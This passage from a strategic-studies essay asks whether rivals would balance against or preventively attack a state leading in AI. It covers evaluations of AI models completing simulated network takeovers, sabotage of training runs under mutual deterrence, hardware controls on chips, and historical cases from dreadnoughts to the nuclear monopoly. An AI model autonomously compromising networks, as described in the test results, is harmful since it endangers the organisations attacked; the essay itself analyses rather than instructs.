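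### Cyber operations

An AI lead turns into a usable capability most directly in hacking, because the model can do much of the work itself and needs no factory. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on expert-level hacking problems that no model could solve before April 2025, and it solved 73 percent of them. It also completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

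The next month AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. In February it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

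The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out that the simulated networks had no active defenders and no security monitoring. The attacks also began after the model had gained access to the network. The results therefore show that a frontier model could do serious damage to a poorly defended company, but not that it could do the same to a military network, which has people watching it and systems cut off from the internet.

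Weisiger notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. He also writes that AI could not reliably cross an air gap, the physical separation of a system from outside networks. This is mostly right, but Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges before 2010, reached machines that were not connected to the internet, probably on a USB drive. An air gap slows an attack and makes it depend on human help, but does not rule it out.

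Defenders can use the same models, but whether they gain as much as attackers depends on how quickly they can fix flaws. A software company can fix a flaw in its own program within days of finding it. A hospital or water company may take months to install the fix, and in the meantime attackers can study the published fix to find the flaw. AI helps both sides find flaws faster, but it does much less to speed up installation, which may have to wait for a busy technician to restart an old machine. So attackers probably gain more against neglected systems, and defenders probably gain more where they control the software and can get the best models first.

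That last condition is how a lead could help the country that holds it. Anthropic gave defenders only a short head start by restricting Mythos Preview, but each new model could bring a similar one for as long as the lead lasts.

Better models would only partly remove the limits of hacking as an offensive weapon. An attack on a rival's command network usually requires long-term access, which the rival may discover, and Winter-Levy adds that the attacker cannot test its malware on the real network without risking a nuclear crisis. Fearon thinks mutual hacking might even make war slightly less likely, because neither side could trust its own systems to work in a complex operation. He is more worried about one-sided superiority. A state that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications would have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least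 at first. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but it is probably the most plausible way for a lead in frontier models to produce a sudden military advantage.

### Does superior strength produce obedience?

Winning battles is only part of political power, because the winner must also get the losers to do what it wants. Weisiger points out that a lack of military strength was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq. AI might help an occupier win a battle in a day without giving it a local government that people would obey.

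AI persuasion might help with this, but Weisiger doubts that any message could convince people to act against their core interests, and he expects those who suspect foreign AI propaganda to become more nationalist. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, however, predicts that AI persuasion will work very well on people without help, but less well on leaders whose own AI systems check what they hear. If this is right, persuasion would be most useful against countries that lack good AI of their own, or that get their AI from the state trying to persuade them.

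Whether a threat works depends as much on the size of the demand as on the strength of the state making it, because a government gives in when resisting looks worse than complying. Winter-Levy estimates that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little influence over Russia on the matters Russia cares about most. The United States also has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but they have not helped it stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

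A state that leads in AI might do better with a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear crisis. For instance, it could build up an overwhelming conventional force near a disputed territory and ask for one concession at a time. But neither side knows in advance which demand will provoke a nuclear crisis, since this can depend on a political leader's pride or fear of a coup.

Economic dependence makes some threats easier to believe, because a supplier can withhold chips or models without sending soldiers, and few countries have another supplier. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) reports that the United States and China together employ 70 percent of the world's top machine learning researchers. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* says AI could transform economic power, and considers this a good fit for a strategy that puts trade and diplomacy ahead of military force.

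But a dependent state does not obey on everything. China supplies much of North Korea's fuel and food, yet North Korea built nuclear weapons despite China's opposition. A regime will endure great hardship to keep what it thinks it needs to survive. Cutting off one customer also gives the others a reason to reduce their own dependence.

Dependence therefore probably works better than force for modest demands, such as excluding a rival's equipment or adopting the supplier's technical standards. A government that needs the best models to protect its networks might readily agree to these, because refusing would harm it more than complying. It would be much less likely to give up territory or change its rulers.

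Modest concessions and economic decline can both add up. The LessWrong essay describes a scenario in which Russia keeps its warheads while AI-run American and Chinese factories outgrow the rest of the world. Nobody could safely invade Russia, but it would have less and less to offer its partners, and its nuclear weapons would do little to win them back.

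## Would a rival attack before the leader pulls away?

In that scenario, Russia waits while its position worsens. A state that foresaw such a decline might instead use force while it still had a chance to prevent the loss. Such a preventive attack would be the most dangerous form of balancing, and in AI it could range from sabotaging a rival's training run to starting a war.

### Why a leader's promises may fail

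Fearon's commitment problem, unlike private information, can cause a war even if both sides fully agree on who is ahead. A rising state may promise to treat its rival well later, but nothing will stop it from demanding more once it is stronger. The rival knows this, so it might fight now. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different causes of war.

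Suppose a leader and a follower dispute something worth 1 in total. The follower's chance of winning a war is *q* now and *r* later. Fighting now would cost the follower *c*, and fighting later would cost the leader *k*. The follower expects *q* − *c* from fighting now. If it waits, the most it can hope for is *r* + *k*, because the leader would rather fight than concede more than that. War now beats the best later deal when

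*q* − *r* > *c* + *k*.

The follower attacks if it expects to lose more strength by waiting than by fighting. The leader could also make concessions today, but these matter little if the later arrangement will last for generations. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the follower's chance of winning now is always 50 percent.

| Situation | Chance of winning later | Value of fighting now | Best deal later | Attack? |
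|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest shift; war costs each side 0.1 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.5 | No |
| Huge shift; same costs | 5% | 0.4 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Modest shift; nuclear war costs each side 0.6 | 40% | −0.1 | 1 | No |
| Huge shift; same nuclear costs | 5% | −0.1 | 0.65 | No |
| Huge shift; AI later cuts the leader's cost to 0.1 | 5% | −0.1 | 0.15 | No |

Nuclear weapons discourage the follower from attacking in two ways. They make war now terrible, and they make the leader more careful later, so the follower has less to fear from waiting. AI that could defeat the follower's deterrent would remove only the second effect. In the last row, the follower expects to lose nearly everything if it waits, but starting a nuclear war would be even worse. The follower is therefore tempted to attack in a way that it thinks will stay limited.

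### When a limited strike looks worthwhile

Suppose the follower considers bombing or hacking the leader's data centres. If the strike works, the present balance survives, which is worth 0.5 to the follower. Otherwise the follower gets the 0.15 from the last row. A strike with an 80 percent chance of working therefore has an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28. Assume also that the follower loses 0.05 if the leader shows restraint and 0.6 if nuclear war follows. Each row below changes one assumption.

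| Change | Striking pays while the chance of nuclear war is below |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| The strike has only a 40% chance of working | 16% |
| The follower considers nuclear war as bad as losing everything | 24% |
| The follower sees only a one-in-four chance that the huge shift will happen | 4% |
| The follower's nuclear deterrent would survive the shift | Never |

After the survival of its deterrent, the follower's belief that the shift is coming matters most to whether it attacks. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It develops a framework of variables that affect the pressure to attack and applies it to three AGI scenarios. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, the four variables are the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well the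 various preventive strategies would work, how much the attacker would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely in absolute terms. They think the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if those leaders also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise with a similar result. A simulated national security adviser led participants in discussing a crisis set on the way to AGI, and those who saw a first-mover advantage urged a more aggressive response.

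Import AI notes that people who expect powerful AI could make an attack more likely by persuading governments that they are right. Keeping quiet may not be safer, because a government that discovers late that it has fallen behind has less time to find a better option than force.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The usual worry is that a desperate follower would attack. One plausible reason for the finding is that a state with AGI has seen what it can do, while a follower has to rely on a forecast. AGI might also make the attack easier. Jacob Stokes of CNAS, an American think tank, wants the United States to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China achieves AGI first, or is about to. Data centres have already been attacked in war, when Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab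 Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the temptation to attack could keep the peace. Under their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), no state would make an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, which threatens retaliation after a nuclear attack, but MAIM threatens to disable an AI project before it can do harm.

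A rival's sabotage could start with covert interference in training runs and escalate to cyberattacks on data centres and then physical strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, want rivals to discuss in advance what would provoke each step, to let each other verify what they are building, and to avoid hardening their projects against sabotage in ways that could look like a drastic escalation.

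Three RAND researchers raised the best-known objections, which one of them restates in a 2026 essay (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to strike.

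Hendrycks and Khoja answer the point about targets by noting that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and too hot to bury easily. They add that most laboratories have lax security and that rivals could block the chip supply chain for months or years. Their reply is weaker if frontier models need fewer chips than outsiders assumed. Nesov estimates 25,000 H100s for the Claude Opus 4 models. The world's chips could in theory fill 800 clusters of that size, and an attacker would have to know which ones mattered.

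But the attacker might not need to do lasting damage. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts sabotage as significant if it delays American AI by at least six months. Chinese models trail by roughly three to ten months, so a six-month delay could erase much of the American lead, at least until the United States rebuilt.

### Where is the red line?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and that the original MAIM proposal falls short. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* likewise contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which has a clear red line.

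Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they do draw a red line, at the point where a huge fleet of AI systems develops its successors with full autonomy. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals have seemed reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

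This is a fair answer to demands for an exact threshold, but it is less convincing on whether a rival could tell that the leader had crossed it. AI already does part of the research at leading laboratories, and the human share could shrink gradually, a change that even Anthropic's researchers would struggle to measure. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also finds that reliable observation is harder than the proposal suggests. Another critic, David Abecassis, warns that the final stage might last only days or weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give it months or years.

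The RAND researchers also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that stops its programme loses about as much as it would in an attack. It might as well continue and hope to finish before it is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat could still steer a determined state away from the most alarming methods and force it to divert money from research to protection. That would slow a race, but it falls well short of the original claim that the threat would deter every state from racing.

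Mazarr's most serious worry is that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and might start a war over a misreading. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would create the same fears without MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government could order sabotage without a doctrine. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that when the two sides play his game once, mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own choice. But adding pre-emptive strikes makes the game less stable, which supports Mazarr.

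Delaney breaks the proposal into three claims and gives each a probability. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will carry out effective sabotage, and if it does, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points would give 39 percent and lowering each by ten would give 15 percent, so the result depends heavily on judgements that nobody can check.

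Russia may pose a greater risk of attack than China. China can hope to catch up, which Delaney counts as a reason for it not to attack. Russia has a weak AI industry and a large nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in this position might prefer outright preventive war if it gave up hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### The debate over China's bomb, 1963–64

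The United States once considered attacking China to stop a technological advance. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a nuclear-armed China. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave his administration options ranging from diplomatic pressure to sabotage, blockade and bombing, including with a tactical nuclear weapon. In July, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. That September, Kennedy discussed commando raids on Chinese nuclear sites with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader.

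A State Department study of April 1964 compared four ways to attack China's nuclear programme: an open American air attack, an attack by Taiwan's air force, sabotage by agents inside China, and raids by Taiwanese teams dropped from the air. It advised against all four unless a wider conflict broke out. A few Chinese bombs would barely change the military balance, because the United States was so much stronger. An attack would probably delay the programme by only a few years, and American intelligence might not have found all the important sites.

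On September 15, 1964, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. They were still willing to explore joint action with the Soviet Union, but its ambassador gave them no encouragement. China tested its first bomb on October 16. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a strike on the suspected plutonium plant would not have stopped the test.

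This fits the first row of the earlier table, since American officials expected a modest shift and saw no reason to fight a war to prevent it. They held back even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, which suggests that a government needs much more than general alarm before it attacks. They also had the same doubts about intelligence and lasting results that the RAND researchers have about AI.

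The comparison with China's early nuclear programme is less reassuring to anyone who expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, since American officials did not think a few Chinese bombs would let China dominate the United States. Governments have also attacked nuclear programmes when they took the threat more seriously, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Neither country had nuclear weapons, though, and an attack on American or Chinese data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power.

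### Hardening, retaliation and reassurance

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack. A state can harden, hide or duplicate its AI facilities so that an attack would probably fail. It can threaten to retaliate. It can also reassure its rival and offer benefits, such as shared technology, that make the status quo more attractive.

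A state cannot retaliate if it does not know who attacked it. A missile attack on a data centre would be easy to trace, but a fire or a corrupted training run might not be. Hardening works better against secret attacks because it doesn't depend on identifying the attacker. In the example above, halving the strike's chance of working cut the risk the follower was willing to accept from 42 percent to 16 percent.

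But hardening takes time, and the commitment problem can return in the meantime. If China could disable American data centres this year but not next year, it would have to decide this year whether to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would therefore leave AI projects vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr agrees, and points out that mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. A state that hardened its data centres slowly and allowed inspections might limit both its vulnerability and its rival's incentive to attack early, although the inspections would also help the rival identify targets.

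Mazarr would add formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress. He thinks these modest promises could help because superintelligence is likely to arrive unevenly, through many small steps. Under Powell's argument, the leader could then compensate the follower a little at each step, so no single step would be worth a war. Mazarr also reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat. If AI starts to improve itself very quickly, that view could change just when there is least time to negotiate.

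### Could a rival believe the leader?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. They see two main obstacles. First, consequences that restrain the United States today might not matter to a state with a decisive advantage. Second, American intentions can change, because officials leave office and because having so much power may change those who hold it.

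The earlier numbers illustrate the first obstacle. After the huge shift, with the follower's deterrent gone, the leader could get 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 by fighting. Keeping a promise of an even split would get it only 0.5, so the promise is believable only if the leader would lose more than 0.35, over a third of everything at stake, by breaking it. Embarrassment is unlikely to do that much damage. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when doing so seemed to benefit the United States.

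A promise doesn't have to remove all of a rival's fear to prevent an attack, however. China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy the Chinese state. In the example, a follower that puts the overall danger at one in four will strike only if it thinks the risk of nuclear war is no more than 4 percent. If it puts the danger below about 18 percent, it won't strike even if it sees no risk of nuclear war. The possibility of reducing a rival's fear enough is probably the best argument for trying restraint.

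American companies would have to take part too. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. A promise from the White House would therefore mean less if American laboratories talked about winning the race.

Some of the measures that Patell and Guest list would go further and make it hard to attack other countries' sovereignty. One is to write respect for sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. Delaney considers a strict version, in which the AI refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and also blocks attempts to build a new AI without this rule. That would bind a future president more tightly than a treaty, but Americans would have to give up control of their most powerful system on this point, and China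 would need proof that no unrestricted copy existed.

Hardware might supply part of the proof. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting a second processor beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove how the chip had been used or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie discuss using such guarantees to preserve a balance of power and protect states' sovereignty. For example, two rivals might agree to limit how much compute each devotes to automated AI research, and the hardware could enforce the limit.

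China would have good reason to suspect a hidden weakness in an American-designed chip, since people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie propose that each bloc supply its own processor, and that the device lock if their outputs differ. A weakness in one would then be useless without a matching weakness in the other.

Inspectors would also have to check the finished devices. If they took apart a random one in every thousand, the chance of catching at least one of *n* altered devices would be

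1 − 0.999^*n*.

The test would have a 0.1 percent chance of catching a single altered device, a 63 percent chance of catching at least one if there were 1,000, and an over 99 percent chance if there were 5,000. It would therefore be good at exposing a secret cluster large enough to train a frontier model, but nearly useless against someone who needs only one altered device to smuggle a finished model out of the system. Aarne and Petrie would add other defences, including cameras and foreign staff in the factories and a register of chips and data centres.

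States would also have to register, retire or monitor the millions of AI chips already in use. The guarantees would last only as long as rivals could inspect the factories. A leader with a decisive advantage could expel the inspectors and build unrestricted chips, so both sides would need the system working before either pulled that far ahead.

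## What earlier technological leads suggest

No state has yet held a decisive lead in AI, so predictions about how others would respond depend partly on how states responded to earlier technological leads. Some scholars have counted how often states balanced across whole international systems. Individual cases, such as Britain's lead in industry and the American nuclear monopoly, give more detail about what rivals and allies did.

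### How often states have balanced

Balance-of-power theory grew out of modern European history, so Europe alone is a weak test of it. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), by William Wohlforth and eight colleagues, looks beyond modern Europe and draws on eight case studies. The studies cover seven systems, since two deal with Rome, and are published in full in *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007).

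| System | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Assyria and its neighbours | 900–600 BCE | Assyria dominated most of the region until a coalition destroyed it |
| Greek cities and Persia | Fifth century BCE | An alliance of Greek cities defeated a Persian invasion, though many other cities submitted |
| The Mediterranean | From about 200 BCE | Rome defeated the other great powers one after another |
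| India | 600–232 BCE | The kingdom of Magadha absorbed its rivals and came to rule most of the subcontinent |
| China | Until 221 BCE | Qin conquered all the other states |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas subdued many neighbours, and Spain then conquered both |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China stood at the top of a fairly stable hierarchy |

The researchers tested the theory in two ways. They first asked whether power stayed balanced, and found that hegemony repeatedly emerged instead. They then asked whether states had at least tried to resist, by forming alliances, building up their own strength or copying the leader's methods. Under this second test, a coalition that fought and lost would still count in the theory's favour.

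However, they counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check the state that might dominate the whole system. They classed joining the strongest power against a hostile neighbour as bandwagoning, although a follower of Walt might call it balancing against the nearer threat.

Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing might fail, besides the temptation to leave it to others. States may misjudge who the real threat is, and help a new hegemon rise by bringing down the old one. A rising state can bribe its enemies' officials. Powerful groups at home may block the reforms a threatened state needs. Conquest can make further conquest easier, if the conqueror is good at turning captured land into taxes and soldiers. AI that sped up its own development could similarly help a leading state gain more power, without conquest.

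The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that Europe kept its balance because states from its edges, notably Russia and the United States, repeatedly intervened against whichever power was rising at the centre. The international system now covers the whole world, so no outside state can play that role among AI rivals. A new AI power would have to be a state already in the system, such as a middle power that made a breakthrough.

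The ancient record is a poor guide in other ways. In farming societies, wealth came mostly from land, so conquest quickly enriched the victor. Modern wealth is harder to seize, and no ancient state had a nuclear deterrent.

Scholars also disagree about whether to judge a balance of power by how long it lasts or by how it ends. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, describes a world of several great powers as the most common arrangement in history and gives China's Warring States as an example. Kaufman and colleagues' book treats the same states as a triumph of domination. Both descriptions are accurate, because the states competed for about 250 years before Qin conquered the last of them. The ending matters more to anyone worried that AI will bring permanent dominance, since that would only have to happen once.

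The European record fits the theory better. In *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999* (2005), Jack Levy and William Thompson found no general tendency to ally against the strongest land power, but alliances became much more likely once it held a third or more of the great powers' military capabilities. Coalitions formed against France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, but usually not against a state that merely had the strongest army.

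*Balancing on Land and at Sea* applied the same question to the leading sea powers of the last five centuries and found nearly the reverse. When naval power was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it.

Counting alliances understates how much states balance, though. *Balancing in Neorealism* (Parent and Rosato, 2015) found that over the past two centuries great powers typically avoided alliances but consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. This finding matters more for AI than the record of coalitions does, because China has no ally that could help it much at the frontier. The leading state could therefore face no hostile alliance and still have a rival working hard to catch up.

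### Why armies caused more alarm than fleets

The blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) quotes Levy and Thompson's explanation. A large army can occupy a country and replace its government, but a navy cannot do this to another great power, and the leading sea powers wanted markets more than European territory. They were also rich, so other states gained by trading with them and could ask for their help against a dangerous neighbour. States might resent the terms of trade, but they feared invasion far more.

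For most states, the American lead in AI currently looks more like sea power. American companies sell products that governments want, and the United States is far from most of its customers. If the comparison holds, a bigger lead might bring the United States more partners rather than more opponents.

The same explanation suggests that China will see things differently, because Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers threaten each other more than they threaten land powers. The United States and China want to sell to the same countries, and each wants to stop the other from setting the terms on which everyone else uses AI.

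The comparison would also fail if AI could disable a nuclear deterrent or take over another country's command networks. Such a lead would threaten governments' survival, as armies do, so the record of coalitions against land powers would be the better guide. But the one-third threshold would be hard to apply, because the United States is far above it in computing power yet only months ahead of China in released models.

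Sea powers could be much less restrained outside Europe. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, the British navy, with steam-powered gunboats, forced China to pay an indemnity, open five ports and give up Hong Kong. The studies of balancing cover great powers, which could mostly defend themselves. A middle power with no AI industry of its own might one day be closer to China's position in 1842 than to Prussia's.

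Levy and Thompson (2007) conclude in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* that both patterns depended on a distinctive set of arrangements and probably do not carry over to other systems.

### Britain's industrial and naval lead

In 1860 Britain's industrial output per person was about three times that of France or the United States, according to Paul Bairoch's estimates in *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980* (1982). Britain also had the largest navy. From 1889 its official policy was to keep a fleet at least equal to the next two combined.

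Rivals could see most of this. Foreign engineers toured British factories, the Great Exhibition of 1851 displayed British machinery and drew six million visits, and naval attachés could count battleships.

Britain tried to slow the spread of its technology by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Neither rule worked very well. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800, and his son later ran one of Europe's largest ironworks there.

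Even so, catching up took generations, because a country needed railways, capital and many trained engineers, not just a few machines. Jeffrey Ding emphasises this slow adoption. By 1900 the United States made about 24 percent of the world's manufactured goods and Britain about 19 percent. Germany's share passed Britain's shortly before 1914.

Single inventions spread much faster than industrial strength. In November 1859, France launched *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad warship, which threatened the value of Britain's wooden fleet. Britain had better ironworks and shipyards, and thirteen months later it launched the larger, iron-hulled *Warrior*.

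Other states responded to Britain's lead mainly by industrialising. The United States and Germany protected their factories with tariffs, but they would have wanted factories even without fearing Britain, so much of this was ordinary commercial policy. No coalition of great powers fought Britain between 1815 and 1914. Its sea power had not always protected it from one, since France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all fought it during the American War of Independence.

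Several states aligned with Britain because another power worried them more. France and the Ottoman Empire fought beside it against Russia in the 1850s, and Japan allied with it in 1902, also with Russia in mind. The United States benefited from British sea power, which helped keep other European empires out of the Americas, without having to pay for it.

### The dreadnought race, 1906 to 1914

HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906. It had ten 12-inch guns, while most battleships had four heavy guns, and its turbines made it faster than any other battleship. It made existing battleships look obsolete. Britain had more of these than any other country, so the new ship also reduced the value of Britain's own lead.

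Suppose the leader has 40 battleships and the follower has 20, and a new type of battleship makes all of them worthless. (The numbers are invented, and old ships in fact kept some value.) If the leader can build four new ships a year and the follower three, the leader goes from having twice as many useful battleships as the follower to having a third more. If the follower can build only two a year, the leader still has twice as many.

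A new type of weapon wipes out a lead in existing ships but not in the capacity to build them. Britain stayed ahead of Germany because its shipyards were faster and it spent more. When war came in 1914, it had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. A new AI training method could similarly make old models less valuable, but the country with the most data centres could probably train the new ones sooner.

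Britain might not have avoided the reset by holding back. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti had published the idea of an all-big-gun battleship in 1903, and the American and Japanese navies were working on similar ships. Admiral John Fisher, who pushed *Dreadnought* through, could reasonably think that somebody would build one soon and that Britain should be first.

Germany's navy laws set out its building plans in public, and a half-finished battleship is hard to hide. Britain nevertheless panicked in 1909 over reports that German yards were secretly building faster than planned. The Admiralty feared that Germany could have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and Britain ordered eight more of its own. Germany had nine by that date. As with the later missile gap, the uncertainty was mostly about the rate of production.

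Germany put its first dreadnought into service in October 1909, less than three years after Britain. Private companies also spread the technology. The British firm Armstrong built *Minas Geraes* for Brazil, which had a dreadnought in 1910, about three years before France did. In *Sea Power*, Koyama, Rahman and Sng (2017) present a simple model in which more powerful and more expensive ships push two rivals' naval spending closer together, and this convergence can lead to a major war that leaves one navy dominant.

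Germany was trying to balance against Britain. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted a fleet large enough that Britain could not fight it without becoming too weak to face other navies. The plan backfired. Britain outbuilt Germany, brought warships home from distant stations and drew closer to its old rivals. It settled colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, and by 1912 Britain and France were dividing naval duties.

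So the coalition formed against the naval challenger rather than the naval leader. Germany's army was probably the main reason, since a country that might defeat France on land would be far more dangerous to Britain if it also controlled the sea. Chan, in *Looking for Balance*, puts more weight on Germany's conduct, which calmed its neighbours' fears under Bismarck and made them worse under Wilhelm II. An American or Chinese leader with the same AI could presumably either calm other countries' fears or make them worse.

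Austria-Hungary stayed with Germany, but Italy, another ally, changed sides in 1915. The Ottoman Empire had paid for two dreadnoughts in British yards, and Britain seized both at the start of the war. The seizure caused great anger and made it easier for the Ottomans to join the war on Germany's side, although their leaders had already been negotiating a secret alliance. Governments that rent AI from a foreign company run a similar risk of losing it in a crisis.

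### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but its lead was limited. It had only about nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and the Soviet Union had a much larger army in Europe. Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 despite the American monopoly.

The existence of the atomic bomb was public knowledge after Hiroshima. Within days, the American government published a general account of how it had built the bomb, but it kept the size of its stockpile secret. The United States was also badly informed about Soviet progress. In July 1949 its intelligence analysts thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949.

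Spies helped the Soviet Union catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave it details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely followed the American design. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. After that the spread slowed, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make and, unlike software, cannot be downloaded.

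In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to give up its nuclear lead. An international authority would have taken control of dangerous nuclear activities, and the United States would have disposed of its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side would take the first risk, and any agreement to limit AI would face the same difficulty while one side was ahead.

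The Soviet Union responded with internal balancing on a huge scale, in a country the war had ruined. Most other industrial countries sided with the United States. Western European governments worried more about the Soviet army than about the American bomb. They asked for American protection, and they founded NATO with the United States and Canada in April 1949, while the American nuclear monopoly was still intact.

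Whether this counts as successful balancing depends on whether one judges states' conduct or the outcome. Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, notes that if only one state offsets the leader, many scholars would say that no balancing has occurred, while others would say that it has worked. AI may produce the same disagreement if China matches the United States while nearly every other state aligns with one of them or hedges.

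### Why Britain and France built bombs of their own

Britain and France built nuclear weapons while allied with the United States, the leader in the technology. British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Early in 1947, a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had complained that the American secretary of state had talked down to him, and he did not want his successors to be treated the same way.

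Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear information with it again. Britain later bought American missiles for its submarines. Its own programme had therefore brought it better access to the leader's technology, but it also became dependent on the leader again.

France doubted American protection more than Britain did. The United States had forced both countries to abandon their attack on Egypt in 1956, and Charles de Gaulle questioned whether an American president would risk New York to save Paris. France built a more independent nuclear force than Britain's.

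Both countries built their bombs for use against the Soviet Union, as insurance against abandonment, and to be taken seriously in Washington. Neither government was trying to offset American strength, although both programmes look like balancing by the test of cost, since each country paid heavily for something its ally already offered to provide. A middle power that spends far more on its own AI than the market would justify may have similar motives, so not all of that spending should be counted as resistance to the United States.

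The British case also suggests that cutting off a capable ally can lead it to start its own programme. But most allies reacted differently. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and American pressure helped stop nuclear weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

### American primacy after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States with no military equal. Monteiro notes in *Unrest Assured* that the US budget for defence research and development alone was 80 percent of China's entire defence spending.

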